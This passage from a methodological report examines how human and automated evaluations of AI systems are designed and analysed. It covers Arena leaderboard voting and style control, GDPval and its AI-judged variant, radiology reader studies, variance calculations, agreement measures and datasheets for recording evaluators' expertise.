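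Uneven vote counts can also make rankings less accurate. According to the University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025), researchers found Bradley–Terry accurate only when every model had a similar number of comparisons, and preferred Glicko, a system used in e-sports. The *Leaderboard Changelog* of LMArena (now Arena) describes a remedy introduced in July 2025, which gives more weight to less frequent comparisons but widens the confidence intervals. Arena now also publishes the range of ranks each model could plausibly hold, given all the models' intervals.

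### Who votes, and on what

Arena's voters write their own cases and know what they meant by them, like the deep-experts in Hwang's study of research reports, but nobody checks how well the voters know the subject. They may have asked because they didn't know the answer, which would make it hard for them to tell a correct answer from a plausible but wrong one.

Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, describes a large community of model enthusiasts on the site. By July 2025, the operators were discarding around 10% of votes because the prompts were too repetitive, and just under 4% because users had tried to make a model reveal its identity. They later began removing users whose voting patterns looked arbitrary.

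Showdown, a rival site, has more information about its voters because its owner, the data company Scale Labs, took their most recent job titles from their resumes. Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used more than 100,000 Showdown comparisons in *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* and found that profession influenced both what people asked and which models they preferred. People in science and engineering mainly wanted problems solved, while lawyers often wanted documents drafted. A change in who visits a voting site could therefore change its ranking even if the models stayed the same.

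In text voting, each voter usually judges only their own prompt, so researchers cannot separate the effect of the evaluator from the effect of the case. Arena's video rankings are an exception because several people can vote on the same pair of clips. In August 2025 the operators added a separate ranking based only on prompt writers' votes. Comparing the two rankings would show whether prompt writers judge differently from other voters.

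### Expert prompts

In November 2025 LMArena introduced the Arena Expert ranking. It uses only the 5.5% of prompts with the most specific requests and the greatest depth of reasoning, whereas the existing "Hard" category includes about a third of prompts. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* gives December 2025 scores for two models, both now superseded.

| Model | All prompts | Expert prompts |
|---|---|---|
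| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1460 | 1545 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1465 | 1440 |

Across all prompts, Claude was practically level with the other model, with an expected win rate of 49%. On expert prompts it led by 105 points, equivalent to a 65% win rate. Models that reason at length before answering also tended to do better on expert prompts, gaining a median of 15 points while the others lost a median of 9. However, the version of Claude Opus 4.5 without lengthy reasoning gained more than the version with it.

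LMArena attributes the wider gaps to experts' higher standards. The data cannot confirm this, because the category selects prompts, not people. An Arena help page says the prompts come from "expert contributors", but the changelog describes only features of the prompts, which an amateur's question can have and an expert's can lack. Even if experts wrote most of the prompts, those prompts are also harder than average, so either the evaluators or the cases could have moved Claude ahead. Having ordinary users judge the same expert prompts and answers would help separate the two effects.

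### Length and formatting

Voters may also reward an answer for being long or neatly laid out. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) analysed Arena votes and found that people's tastes differed mainly over style, such as tone, formatting and length.

Arena's "style control" adds variables to the Bradley–Terry model for the differences in length and formatting between the two answers. The scores then estimate how voters would choose if both answers were equally long and similarly formatted. When the operators first published the adjustment in August 2024, small models such as GPT-4o mini fell below most of the leading ones, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. With the same adjustment, it tied for first place on hard prompts. The scores for Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 include this adjustment, so length and formatting are unlikely to explain why their order changed.

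The adjustment can also remove real quality. An answer may be longer because it covers an exception the other missed, and a table may be the clearest format. Someone choosing a model for everyday use should probably look at both rankings, since they will read the answers as the model writes them.

### Tuning a model for the voters

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, published in April 2025 by researchers from the AI company Cohere, several universities and the Allen Institute for AI, argued that large developers could exploit the site by testing many private versions of a model and publishing only the best. Meta had tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. If ten versions are equally good and each score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 15 points too high on average, just by luck.

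The paper also found that large companies received far more of the site's data than others did. In one of its experiments, a model trained on more Arena data did much better on Arena-Hard, an automatic test built from the site's prompts.

The operators replied that a company which chose to submit fewer versions had not been treated unfairly, and that the training experiment measured an LLM judge's preferences instead of human votes. The second point is fair, although the automatic test's rankings are close to those from human votes. The first point does not address the statistical objection, though collecting new votes can. Since September 2025 the site has marked a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after its release.

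New votes correct a high early ranking that came from luck, but not an advantage gained by designing a model to please voters. Meta submitted a version of Llama 4 that ranked near the top, and the version it released to the public ranked far lower. Voters may have sincerely preferred the submitted version, but people could not download it. In a statement quoted by Willison, the leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model for human preference, and they changed their rules.

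### Choosing between the two designs

A law firm that wants to know whether a model can draft a usable contract would learn more from GDPval, where lawyers examined complete documents against a brief, than from public votes. But each occupation contributes five tasks to GDPval's overall score, so one that employs a few thousand people counts as much as one that employs millions. The score also covers only separate assignments, and a model could match professionals on all of them without being able to do the whole job.

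A company that runs a general chatbot has better reason to consult Arena. Like Arena's users, its customers ask whatever they like and decide for themselves whether they are satisfied, and their prompts change as their interests do. GDPval's tasks stay the same and include few of the short, vague requests that make up ordinary conversation. But Arena's result applies to people who chose to visit a site for comparing models, and it measures which answer they preferred, not which was correct. The argument for accepting readers' preferences as the standard is reasonable for fiction but much weaker for a tax calculation.

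### Replacing the professionals with language models

GDPval takes nearly two hours per comparison, which is too slow for most developers to repeat, so Patwardhan and colleagues built a grader from GPT-5. The grader agreed with professionals 65.7% of the time, while professionals agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. Calling everything a tie would score at least 50%, so the grader achieved only about three-quarters of the professionals' margin over that baseline. It agreed with professionals less often on work by OpenAI's stronger models, possibly because models tend to favour their own output. It also could not reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, including some that required internet access.

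The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis runs GDPval-AA, a widely used automated version of GDPval. Its first edition had a single judge, Gemini 3 Pro, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. The current edition, v2.1, uses three: GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5. One of them judges each comparison without knowing which models produced the two submissions, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. These are the leading results on its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, with the range of ranks that Arena's method would give each.

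| Model and setting | Score | 95% interval | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 1866 | 1840–1892 | 1–6 |
| Muse Wonder Full (max) | 1857 | 1832–1882 | 1–7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1856 | 1829–1883 | 1–7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (max) | 1838 | 1815–1861 | 1–7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (xhigh) | 1836 | 1814–1858 | 1–7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 1830 | 1803–1857 | 1–7 |
| Qwen4 Max | 1809 | 1785–1833 | 2–8 |

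Any of the top six models could plausibly be the best. Four of them are Anthropic's, as is one of the three judges, but Meta's Muse and Moonshot's Kimi came second and third even though neither company had a model among the judges. All three judges may still be biased in the same way, for example towards reports that look thorough.

GDPval-AA also changed what the test measures, because its judges compare models with each other, whereas OpenAI's graders compared each model's work with a professional's. GDPval-AA fixes its scale by giving DeepSeek V4.1 Flash a score of 1600, so a score of 1866 does not show whether a professional would have done better. An earlier edition reportedly set human work at about 1000. According to Blockchain.News' *GDPval AA v2 Benchmark Faces Credibility Questions* (2026), the business scholar Ethan Mollick criticised that edition for relying on AI judges and for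 the unclear basis of its human score.

Developers already use the automated scores to measure progress in training. In *WorkFactory*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model on professional tasks that AI had helped to construct, and its score on v2.1 rose from 879 to 1565. By the usual formula, the trained model would win 98% of comparisons with the original. An improvement that large is probably real, but professionals might judge it to be larger or smaller. In machine translation, a system trained with automatic metrics ranked first on such metrics but did much worse with human judges.

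Some automated versions keep the comparison with people. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to compare models' work with professionals' on all 220 tasks. It agreed with human experts on 23 of the 32 comparisons used to check it, or 72%. That figure is not directly comparable with OpenAI's 66%, because the check counted a tie as a win for the model. With so few comparisons, the true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 84%.

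Zeinali and colleagues also varied the human baseline, using one set of professional work produced without AI and one produced with it. The open model GLM 5.2 matched or beat the AI-assisted work only about half as often as it did the unassisted work. For an employer whose staff already use AI, the assisted work is the more relevant standard, and a win rate against unassisted work will overstate what full automation would add.

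## Radiology reader studies and the separation of evaluator, case and system effects

Radiology researchers also compare professionals' work with and without AI, and they have a standard design that accounts for chance in the choice of both people and cases. In a multi-reader multi-case study, several doctors ("readers") examine the same set of medical images under two or more conditions, typically with and without an AI aid. The design is fully crossed if every reader examines every image in every condition.

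### Twenty-four physicians and 238 X-rays

Anderson, Tarder-Stoll and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning improves physician accuracy in the comprehensive detection of abnormalities*, tested software that draws boxes around suspicious areas of a chest X-ray. Some of the researchers worked for Imagen Technologies, which developed the software.

The readers were 24 physicians, six each from radiology, internal medicine, family medicine and emergency medicine. Each read 238 X-rays in two sessions at least 28 days apart, so they would be unlikely to remember the images. They had the software's help with half of the X-rays in the first session and with the other half in the second. They decided whether each X-ray showed anything abnormal in eight categories, such as lungs or bones, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Three expert radiologists had separately labelled every X-ray, and their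 majority opinion counted as the right answer.

The main measure of accuracy was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a reader gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen abnormal case than to a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect accuracy gives 1.

| Readers | AUC alone | AUC with AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 24 physicians | 0.773 | 0.874 | 0.101 |
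| Radiologists | 0.865 | 0.900 | 0.035 |
| Internal medicine physicians | 0.800 | 0.895 | 0.095 |

The overall and specialty figures use different calculations, so the rows are not directly comparable. Every physician improved, and the share of abnormalities they missed fell from 24.3% to 14.4%.

The radiologists gained less than the internal medicine physicians. This is a system×evaluator interaction, with the two reading conditions in place of two systems. The remaining difference between radiologists and other physicians was not significant (p = 0.092), so Anderson and colleagues conclude that the software eliminated the gap, but this result is weak evidence that no gap remained.

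Specialists sometimes gain about as much from AI software as non-specialists do. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* lists reader studies of products approved in Japan. With one product, radiologists' accuracy score rose from 0.713 to 0.772 and non-specialists' from 0.714 to 0.771.

Anderson and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.101 to 0.102 for the average gain, which looks far too narrow to include the uncertainty from the choice of readers. Before the study, they calculated that 24 physicians and 238 X-rays would give them a little over a 90% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.04. That corresponds to a 95% interval of about ±0.024, at least 20 times as wide as the published one. The software almost certainly helped these physicians, but its average benefit for others is much less certain than the published interval implies.

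### What the US regulator asks for

The US Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) gives recommendations for testing software that points out possible abnormalities. Under this guidance, manufacturers should report the readers' qualifications, experience and training, and justify the number of readers and cases. The readers should represent the doctors who will use the product, which a few people from the same clinic may not do. Confidence intervals should account for variation among both readers and cases.

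*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026) describes its 22 readers in detail. All held the national screening programme's accreditation, and only one had used AI before. They had between 3 and 36 years' experience and read between 2,300 and 15,000 examinations a year.

The FDA accepts cases from consecutive patients who meet set criteria. Because few of these patients may have the disease, it also allows enrichment, which means adding diseased cases. It allows "stress tests" with more difficult images than doctors normally see, but advises against choosing cases based on how the software performed on them.

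Enrichment has drawbacks besides the risk of spectrum bias. Suppose a reader detects 90% of cancers and wrongly flags 10% of healthy patients. If half the patients in the study have cancer, 90% of the patients the reader flags will have it, but if only 1% have cancer, that figure falls to 8%. Readers may also notice that disease is unusually common in the study and start reporting it more readily, which the FDA calls context bias. A stress test can exaggerate an aid's average benefit if the aid helps most with difficult images.

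In Anderson's study, 190 of the 238 X-rays had at least one abnormality, but the set was only slightly enriched overall. The experts gave positive labels in 28.8% of category judgements, compared with 27.4% for a random sample of 20,000 X-rays from the same period. The extra cases mainly ensured that each category had at least ten abnormal examples.

FDA still insists on reviewing such tests. *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* (Carey) reports that in April 2026 the agency refused a request to exempt some radiology AI from review before sale. The agency said that, over several years, it had at some point put on hold every application it eventually cleared for one type of product, and that problems with performance testing were among the reasons each time. It has not decided how to evaluate devices based on generative AI, and in August it asked for public comments on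 the question (FDA, 2026).

### From readers to graders

The physicians in Anderson's study diagnosed patients and did not rate the software. The study measured the software's value by how much more accurate they were when they used it. The design also applies to studies in which people grade AI outputs, because both kinds of study involve evaluators, cases and systems. A grading study can compare two AI systems instead of two reading conditions and collect ratings instead of diagnoses, but its organisers still need to know whether other evaluators or other cases would have given the same result.

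The statistics are also similar. Anderson and colleagues used the Dorfman-Berbaum-Metz method, which recalculates each reader's AUC with one image left out at a time. This produces a value for each combination of reader, image and condition, which researchers can analyse much as they would a rating.

Grading AI outputs is simpler than a radiology reader study in one respect, because an evaluator can compare two systems' outputs side by side without waiting a month to forget the first. But there is often no reference answer to show which evaluators are right.

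### Why both evaluators and cases are samples

In *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973), the psychologist Herbert Clark criticised how researchers analysed language experiments. A researcher might compare how quickly people recognise nouns and verbs, using 20 of each. The analysis would allow for other people responding differently, but would treat the 40 words as if they were the only ones in the language. Different nouns and verbs might have given the opposite result.

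Charles Judd, Jacob Westfall and David Kenny showed in 2012 that social psychologists were making the same mistake with materials such as photographs of faces. Ignoring the choice of materials can produce false positives far more often than the 5% that researchers expect. They recommended statistical models that treat both participants and materials as random samples.

AI evaluations can have too few cases or too few evaluators. The study of literary imitations had hundreds of readers but only 30 fine-tuned excerpts, while many expert evaluations have hundreds of cases but only two or three experts.

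### The variance of a difference between two systems

Suppose *R* evaluators all rate systems A and B on the same *C* cases. In the rating model, subtracting B's rating from A's cancels the evaluator's general severity and the case's general difficulty. Three sources of chance variation remain in the average difference.

The first is system×evaluator. Each evaluator has one such term for A and another for B. If the terms are independent and each has variance σ²(system×evaluator), their difference has twice that variance. Averaging over *R* evaluators divides it by *R*. The same reasoning applies to system×case, except that the average is over *C* cases. The residual is different in every rating, so averaging divides its variance by *R* × *C*. Adding the three gives:

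variance of (A − B) = 2[σ²(system×evaluator)/*R* + σ²(system×case)/*C* + σ²(residual)/(*RC*)]

The standard error, which measures how far the result is likely to be from the true difference, is the square root of this. With invented variances of 0.04 for system×evaluator, 0.25 for system×case and 0.5 for the residual, three evaluators and 100 cases give:

2[0.04/3 + 0.25/100 + 0.5/300] = 0.035, and √0.035 = 0.187

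| Evaluators | Cases | Ratings per system | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 0.187 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 0.166 |
| 6 | 100 | 600 | 0.141 |
| 6 | 50 | 300 | 0.163 |

Using ten times as many cases reduces the standard error by only 11%, while adding three evaluators reduces it by 24%. Adding evaluators helps more even though the system×evaluator variance is the smallest of the three, because that variance is divided by only 3 and the others by at least 100. With three evaluators, the standard error cannot fall below 0.163 however many cases they judge, whereas six evaluators reach 0.163 with 50 cases.

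A panel of two or three experts can therefore produce thousands of ratings and still leave the ranking of systems uncertain. With three evaluators and 100 cases, a lead of less than about 0.37 points (1.96 standard errors) could easily be chance. The true threshold is higher, because 1.96 is too small a multiplier for so few evaluators.

*External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* shows how much one radiologist can affect a small panel's average result. Three radiologists looked for a bowel obstruction in children's X-rays. With AI, their average specificity (the share of unaffected children they correctly cleared) rose by 15.9 percentage points to 93%. One radiologist, who started at 55%, gained 37.6 points, while the other two, who started at 87% and 89%, gained an average of about 5 points. A hospital whose radiologists resemble those two should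 expect a gain much smaller than the panel's average.

A small panel also makes it hard to say why evaluators differ. *Enhancing Radiologist Efficiency with AI* used three radiologists, with nine, five and two years' experience. If the least experienced had gained most from the software, the study could not have shown whether this was due to inexperience or something else about that person.

### When more evaluators are not the answer

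The advantage of adding evaluators depends on the invented variances. If the system×evaluator variance were 0.001 instead of 0.04, the standard error with three evaluators would be 0.095 for 100 cases and 0.039 for 1,000. Using six evaluators with 100 cases would reduce it only from 0.095 to 0.084. The variance may be closer to this lower value when people check answers against a precise guide than when they judge prose.

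The formula also assumes that the organisers want to generalise to other evaluators. If a clinic only wants to know which system its three doctors prefer, those doctors are the whole population of interest. The system×evaluator term then drops out, and the standard error with 100 cases falls from 0.187 to 0.091.

Organisers who want to generalise need to estimate the variances, and three evaluators give a very poor estimate of how much evaluators vary. Published estimates may also be for the wrong source of variance. In *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* (2026), differences between 16 patients accounted for less than 11% of the variance in AI raters' scores on six of seven questions. This variation cancels out when systems are compared on the same patients, and its size doesn't show whether the difference between systems would change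 from patient to patient.

A fully crossed design is also not always the best use of evaluators' time. The FDA notes that it has the greatest statistical power for a given number of cases, but experts' time is often scarcer than cases. Suppose 30 evaluators each judge both systems on ten cases of their own. They produce 300 ratings per system, the same number as three evaluators judging 100 shared cases, but the standard error is 0.088 instead of 0.187. However, the organisers cannot measure agreement because no two evaluators see the same case. Giving everyone a few shared cases would be a sensible compromise.

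### Intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures agreement on numerical scores. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the outputs, as opposed to differences between evaluators or noise. A common version for a single evaluator's score is:

ICC = variance between outputs / (variance between outputs + variance between evaluators + residual variance)

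If these variances are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, the ICC is 0.6. An estimated ICC can be negative, even though the true share of variance cannot. Researchers estimate the variance between outputs by measuring how much the outputs' average scores vary and subtracting the variation that disagreement alone would produce. If the averages vary less than that, the estimate is negative.

In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis*, Yao, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether a package of research procedures from their own company, AIPOCH, improved AI models' work on a lung cancer project. Two experts rated 21 outputs from 1 to 7 for overall quality, without knowing which models had used the package. Outputs made with it averaged 5.50 and the others 5.11, but the intraclass correlation for a single rating was −0.15, which indicates no reliable agreement between the experts. Their scores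 for the same output differed by an average of 0.67 points, more than the 0.39-point difference between the two groups of outputs.

A difference of 0.39 could still be real despite disagreement of that size, because averaging removes some of the noise. Having only two experts and one task is a more serious problem. With one task, *C* would be 1 in the variance formula, so the system×case term would not shrink. The published confidence interval of −0.04 to 0.90 came from averaging the experts' scores and resampling the outputs, so it does not include the variation that would come from using different experts or a different project. Yao and colleagues present the result as exploratory.

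Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, found much higher agreement. Five senior practitioners scored reports by 16 language models and 60 physicians on 60 outpatient cases, and the ICCs for nine criteria ranged from 0.748 to 0.940. These ICCs are for the average of the five experts' scores. For a single expert, the Spearman–Brown formula gives 0.37 to 0.76, still far above −0.15.

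The experts also had an easier job than Yao's experts, because some of the outputs were terrible. One model gave the same diagnosis in 42 of the 60 cases, and another prescribed the same herbal mixture in 32. Evaluators with different standards could agree that these were worse than a competent report. For prescriptions, the ICC was 0.903 for the models' reports and 0.668 for the physicians', equivalent to 0.65 and 0.29 for a single expert. The same experts judged both sets of reports by the same criterion, so the gap must come from the reports. A developer could raise the ICC of almost any evaluation by adding an obviously bad system.

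### Estimating severity and difficulty

Exam designers have long used the Rasch model, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. A "many-facet" version adds the severity of whoever marks the answer. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, applied it to news summaries scored from 1 to 5:

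log[P(*c* + 1) / P(*c*)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ

The left side compares the chances of two neighbouring scores, such as 4 and 3. On the right, θ is the summary's quality, ρ is the evaluator's severity, δ is how hard it is to score well on the criterion, and τ is how hard it is to move up from the lower score to the higher one.

Suppose θ is 1.5, δ is 0.2 and τ is 0.3. For an evaluator with a severity of 0.5, the total is 1.5 − 0.2 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.5, so a score of 4 is e^0.5 ≈ 1.6 times as likely as a 3. For a stricter evaluator with a severity of 1.5, the total is −0.5, and a 4 is 0.6 times as likely as a 3. The software finds the values that best fit all the scores together.

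Such models are most useful when evaluators judge different outputs, because differences in severity then do not cancel out. They can correct the score of an output judged by a harsh evaluator, provided that several evaluators have scored enough of the same outputs to link everyone's scores. The basic version also assumes that an evaluator is equally strict with everything. Someone who is harsh only about long-winded answers will look inconsistent, because the model leaves the interaction between evaluator and type of answer in the residual.

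Cong and colleagues used those residuals to find out which summaries were hard to judge. They fitted one model to the scores of eight people and another to those of 17 small open language models. Then they measured how far each summary's scores on each criterion were from the fitted model's predictions. Estimates of quality from people and language models had a correlation of 0.37, but their residuals had a rank correlation of only 0.09. Using only the three expert annotators and the larger language models raised the correlation for quality to 0.69, but the rank correlation for residuals stayed at 0.09.

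Language models' scores were also unusually erratic when they judged whether a summary was consistent with the original article, while people's scores were more erratic when they judged whether it was coherent. A language model that ranks outputs much as people do can therefore still be poor at predicting which cases people will find hard.

### Is the disagreement in the evaluator or the case?

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, reached a more optimistic conclusion about language models as guides to difficulty. They repeated text-classification tasks from 14 political science papers, such as deciding whether a passage was about taxes. The annotators were 13 language models, 165 crowd workers and the three researchers, who were PhD students.

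For two of the tasks, they also recruited political scientists who worked on the subject, two for climate change as a security issue and three for fiscal policy. These experts labelled 20 texts per task, the ten on which the language models agreed most and the ten on which the models agreed least. The table shows how often two members of the same group gave the same label.

| Group | Texts on which models agreed | Texts that divided models |
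|---|---|---|
| Subject experts | 93% | 60% |
| PhD students | 93% | 60% |
| Crowd workers | 60% | 66% |

The same experts followed the same instructions throughout, so a lack of expertise cannot explain why their agreement fell from 93% to 60%. Something about the texts made them harder to classify. With two possible labels, 60% is not much better than the 50% expected from random labelling. Crowd workers' agreement did not fall, possibly because it was already low. Across all 14 tasks, however, they disagreed more on the texts that divided the models.

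The sample is small, with five experts and 40 texts from the two extremes. The result also does not show that both labels were defensible, because a text can have a right answer that half of the experts miss. The conflict with Cong and colleagues' finding may be due to differences in the tasks. Nakamura and colleagues used yes-or-no questions and included much stronger models, while Cong and colleagues removed the effects of quality and severity before comparing what was left.

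Some disagreement comes from the instructions rather than the evaluator or the text. On one task, the PhD students' agreement rose from a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.27 to 0.64 after they rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. It probably helped that they had written the new rules and were labelling the same texts again. But several language models also agreed with the students much more closely, which suggests that the instructions themselves had improved.

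How organisers collect judgements can also matter. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) compared five readers' labels for cell nuclei with the fixed output of an AI system. Each reader had labelled many of the same nuclei under two procedures. In 19.6% of cases, the reader agreed with the AI under one procedure but not the other. These shifts were split almost evenly, with 515 in one direction and 503 in the other, so the overall rate of agreement hardly changed. Some of the shifts may be ordinary inconsistency, which the organisers could measure by having readers repeat the same procedure.

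Organisers with a fully crossed set of ratings can start by checking where evaluators disagree. If one evaluator differs from the rest on most cases, like the radiologist who started at 55%, a larger panel will show whether that person is unusual. If the whole panel splits on the same few cases, the organisers should first check whether the instructions cover those cases, because adding evaluators would only measure the split more precisely.

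## How to record expertise and case selection

Readers can work out whether a disagreement comes from the evaluators or the cases only if the organisers publish who judged what, and many don't. As Belz and Thomson point out in *HEDS 3.0* (2025), researchers in natural language processing often report only the number of evaluators, the names of the criteria and a table of average ratings. These details don't show what the evaluators knew or how the researchers chose the cases.

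### Measures of expertise

Each of the usual ways to measure an evaluator's expertise leaves something out.

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Training or a job title | Whether the training covers the case in question |
| Years of practice | Length of experience | Whether the work gave useful feedback |
| Self-rating | What people think they know | Modesty, vanity and different ideas of what "expert" means |
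| Knowledge test | Facts about the subject | Skill at judging an output, and any topic not on the test |
| Familiarity with each item | How close someone's experience is to a case | Whether that experience improves the judgement |
| Consistency on repeated items | Whether someone would give the same judgement again | Mistakes the person makes every time |

People with the same credential can judge very differently. In *JUDGEBERT*, Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo simplify passages from French-language Canadian insurance forms, then asked five law students whether the legal meaning had survived. The paper calls the students "legal experts", which is fair compared with the general public but less so compared with insurance lawyers. On a scale from 1 to 10, the students gave the same score only 26% of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.10. Three tended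 to be lenient and two strict. Beauchemin and colleagues suggest that the students used their legal knowledge to fill in context that the isolated passages lacked. A reader could start to test that explanation by comparing which areas of law each student had studied, but the label "law student" doesn't give that information.

Seniority may not help much either. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, asked 48 journal editors and editorial board members to sort short pitches for management research into four levels of quality. Another 174 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers did the same. An answer counted as correct if it matched the standing of the journal that had published the study. On average, the senior panel got 36% right and the junior panel 32%, compared with 25% for guessing. Career stage did not predict accuracy,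 nor did participants' ratings of their confidence and topic familiarity for each pitch.

This is discouraging for anyone designing a record of expertise, but the study could have missed real differences in skill. Each senior evaluator judged only eight pitches. Someone whose true accuracy is 36% would get between one and five of them right 94% of the time, so most of the differences between individual scores could be luck. The test of familiarity is more reliable because it uses all 384 senior ratings, but if half of them came from people who knew the topic well, an advantage of less than about ten percentage points would not be statistically significant. Gong and colleagues had also removed the methods and results from the pitches, so an editor who is good at spotting flawed experiments had no chance to show it.

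Self-ratings did better in *ExPerT* (Park, Tark and Gong, 2026), in which 40 university students used a chatbot to research one topic each in chemistry, computer science and business. For each topic, they rated their expertise on five levels from novice to expert and took a multiple-choice quiz scored out of 9. In chemistry, students who rated themselves proficient or expert averaged 7.3, and those who rated themselves novices averaged 5.1. Scores also rose with self-rated level in the other two subjects. However, the top groups were small, and the students took the quiz after spending 25 minutes on each topic, so it also measured what they had just learned.

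The students also rated themselves before every question they typed to the chatbot. Within a session, their ratings rose as they learned and fell when they met an unfamiliar concept, which a single rating per person would have hidden. Software predicted the ratings from the wording of a question and the rhythm of the typing, with an average error of 0.4 levels. It needed ten earlier questions from the same student, and it predicts how much people think they know, which may differ from their actual knowledge.

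Asking experts to describe their judgement at length may add less than hoped. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) worked with nine experts who had scored AI-generated business proposals on criteria such as technical validity and market size. The experts described their professional background, explained how they assigned scores, and gave reasons for their scores on a few examples. Lin and colleagues used this information to adjust a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and counted how often its score for a proposal exactly matched the expert's.

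Given only the expert's background, the model matched between 20% and 39% of the scores. Adding the expert's stated criteria reduced the match for seven of the nine experts, in one case from 32% to 18%. Lin and colleagues think experts rely partly on knowledge they cannot put into words. They also note that the experts filled in the questionnaire after scoring, so the criteria may be rationalisations. But the model, a small one released in 2024, may be bad at applying written criteria, and a person with the same descriptions might have predicted the scores better. The result is therefore only weak support for leaving the descriptions out, though it is a good reason to publish experts' individual scores alongside them.

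Evaluators and items match most closely when authors judge answers about their own papers. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) tried this with scientists in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*. One question was about how a team had tested an array of microphones before using it. A model developer noted that the answer lacked detail and left out crucial information. The scientist could identify the omission as the first main test, which had provided most of the lessons for improving the array, and classed it partly as an error of chronology. These two judgements record the difference between a near-expert and a deep-expert on a single item. But authors can miss errors even in answers about their own papers. When ten more scientists judged such answers, a list of error types seemed to help them find invented details and faulty citations they had overlooked.

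Repeated items test whether a person scores consistently, but a person can do that by giving every output a 3. The psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau therefore proposed dividing the variance of a person's scores across different items by the variance of their scores when the same item is repeated. If the two variances are 1.2 and 0.3, the ratio is 4. If both are 0.4, the ratio is 1, which means the person's scores differ as much between two readings of one output as between two outputs. A high ratio doesn't show that the person is right, because someone who always prefers the longer answer would also get one.

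For most evaluations, the most useful single measure is probably the evaluator's familiarity with each item, as long as the scale refers to something the evaluator has done. Other people can check a statement like "I have handled several cases like this", and it leaves less room for interpretation than "very familiar", which means different things to a modest person and a vain one.

### The Human Evaluation Datasheet

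*The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (Shimorina and Belz, 2021) introduced HEDS, a form on which researchers in natural language processing record how they ran an evaluation. These are its fields for evaluators and for the choice of outputs.

| Field | What the researchers enter |
|---|---|
| Size of the sample | Number of outputs judged per system |
| Selection of outputs | Random; random within set categories; by hand with no criterion; by hand for balance or variety; other |
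| Statistical power | The result of a calculation and the code for it |
| Number of evaluators | A whole number |
| Kind of evaluators | Experts or non-experts; paid or unpaid; known to the researchers or not; whether any researchers took part |
| Recruitment | Free text, including who was eligible |
| Training | Free text, including any practice |
| Other characteristics | Free text |

The "experts" box is defined as "participants are considered domain experts", without specifying who decides. One of the form's examples is nurses judging software that writes reports for intensive care. A newly qualified nurse and a consultant with 20 years in intensive care would both count as experts, although they might want different things from a report. Researchers can, but don't have to, add such details under other characteristics, along with anything they know about the evaluators' positionality.

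Later versions improved the form. In version 3.0, Belz and Thomson split the question about the kind of evaluators into four, so that researchers have to address expertise, payment, acquaintance and authorship one at a time. They also separated agreement between evaluators from each evaluator's agreement with their own earlier judgements. However, the form still records expertise for the panel as a whole and has no field for how well each evaluator knew each case.

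The HEDS field for selection covers only the last step, in which researchers pick outputs from a larger set, but the important decisions may come earlier. Beauchemin and colleagues, who completed a HEDS form for their insurance study, searched the insurance forms by hand for passages of one to five sentences. They left out titles and similar boilerplate, and kept only passages with a readability score of 50 or less, which indicates difficult text. From the resulting 312 passages, they picked 297 at random for the evaluation and used the other 15 for practice.

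"Random" would accurately describe that last step. But a reader who saw only that entry would not know that the researchers had already removed the easy passages, and might expect GPT-4 Turbo to perform the same on a whole contract. In this case, the paper explains the selection rules.

### SPHERE, TRIPOD-LLM and CHART

The SPHERE card, from Ma and colleagues, is much shorter than HEDS. Researchers use it to state what they evaluated, how, with whom and over what period, and how they validated the result. They can record human evaluators as experts, users or both, which is an advantage over HEDS because the opinions of a system's users may matter most.

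Ma and colleagues filled in a card describing a test of AngleKindling, a tool that helps journalists find angles for stories. The entry for evaluators begins "12 professional journalists (domain experts, intended users)" and adds that all were English speakers based in the United States. The card does not describe the material the journalists worked on, so a reader cannot tell whether it was routine or unusual, or whether it fell within each journalist's specialty. The card covers 18 aspects of an evaluation, but not the choice of cases. In the accompanying text, Ma and colleagues do recommend representative data and warn that average performance can differ greatly from the worst case.

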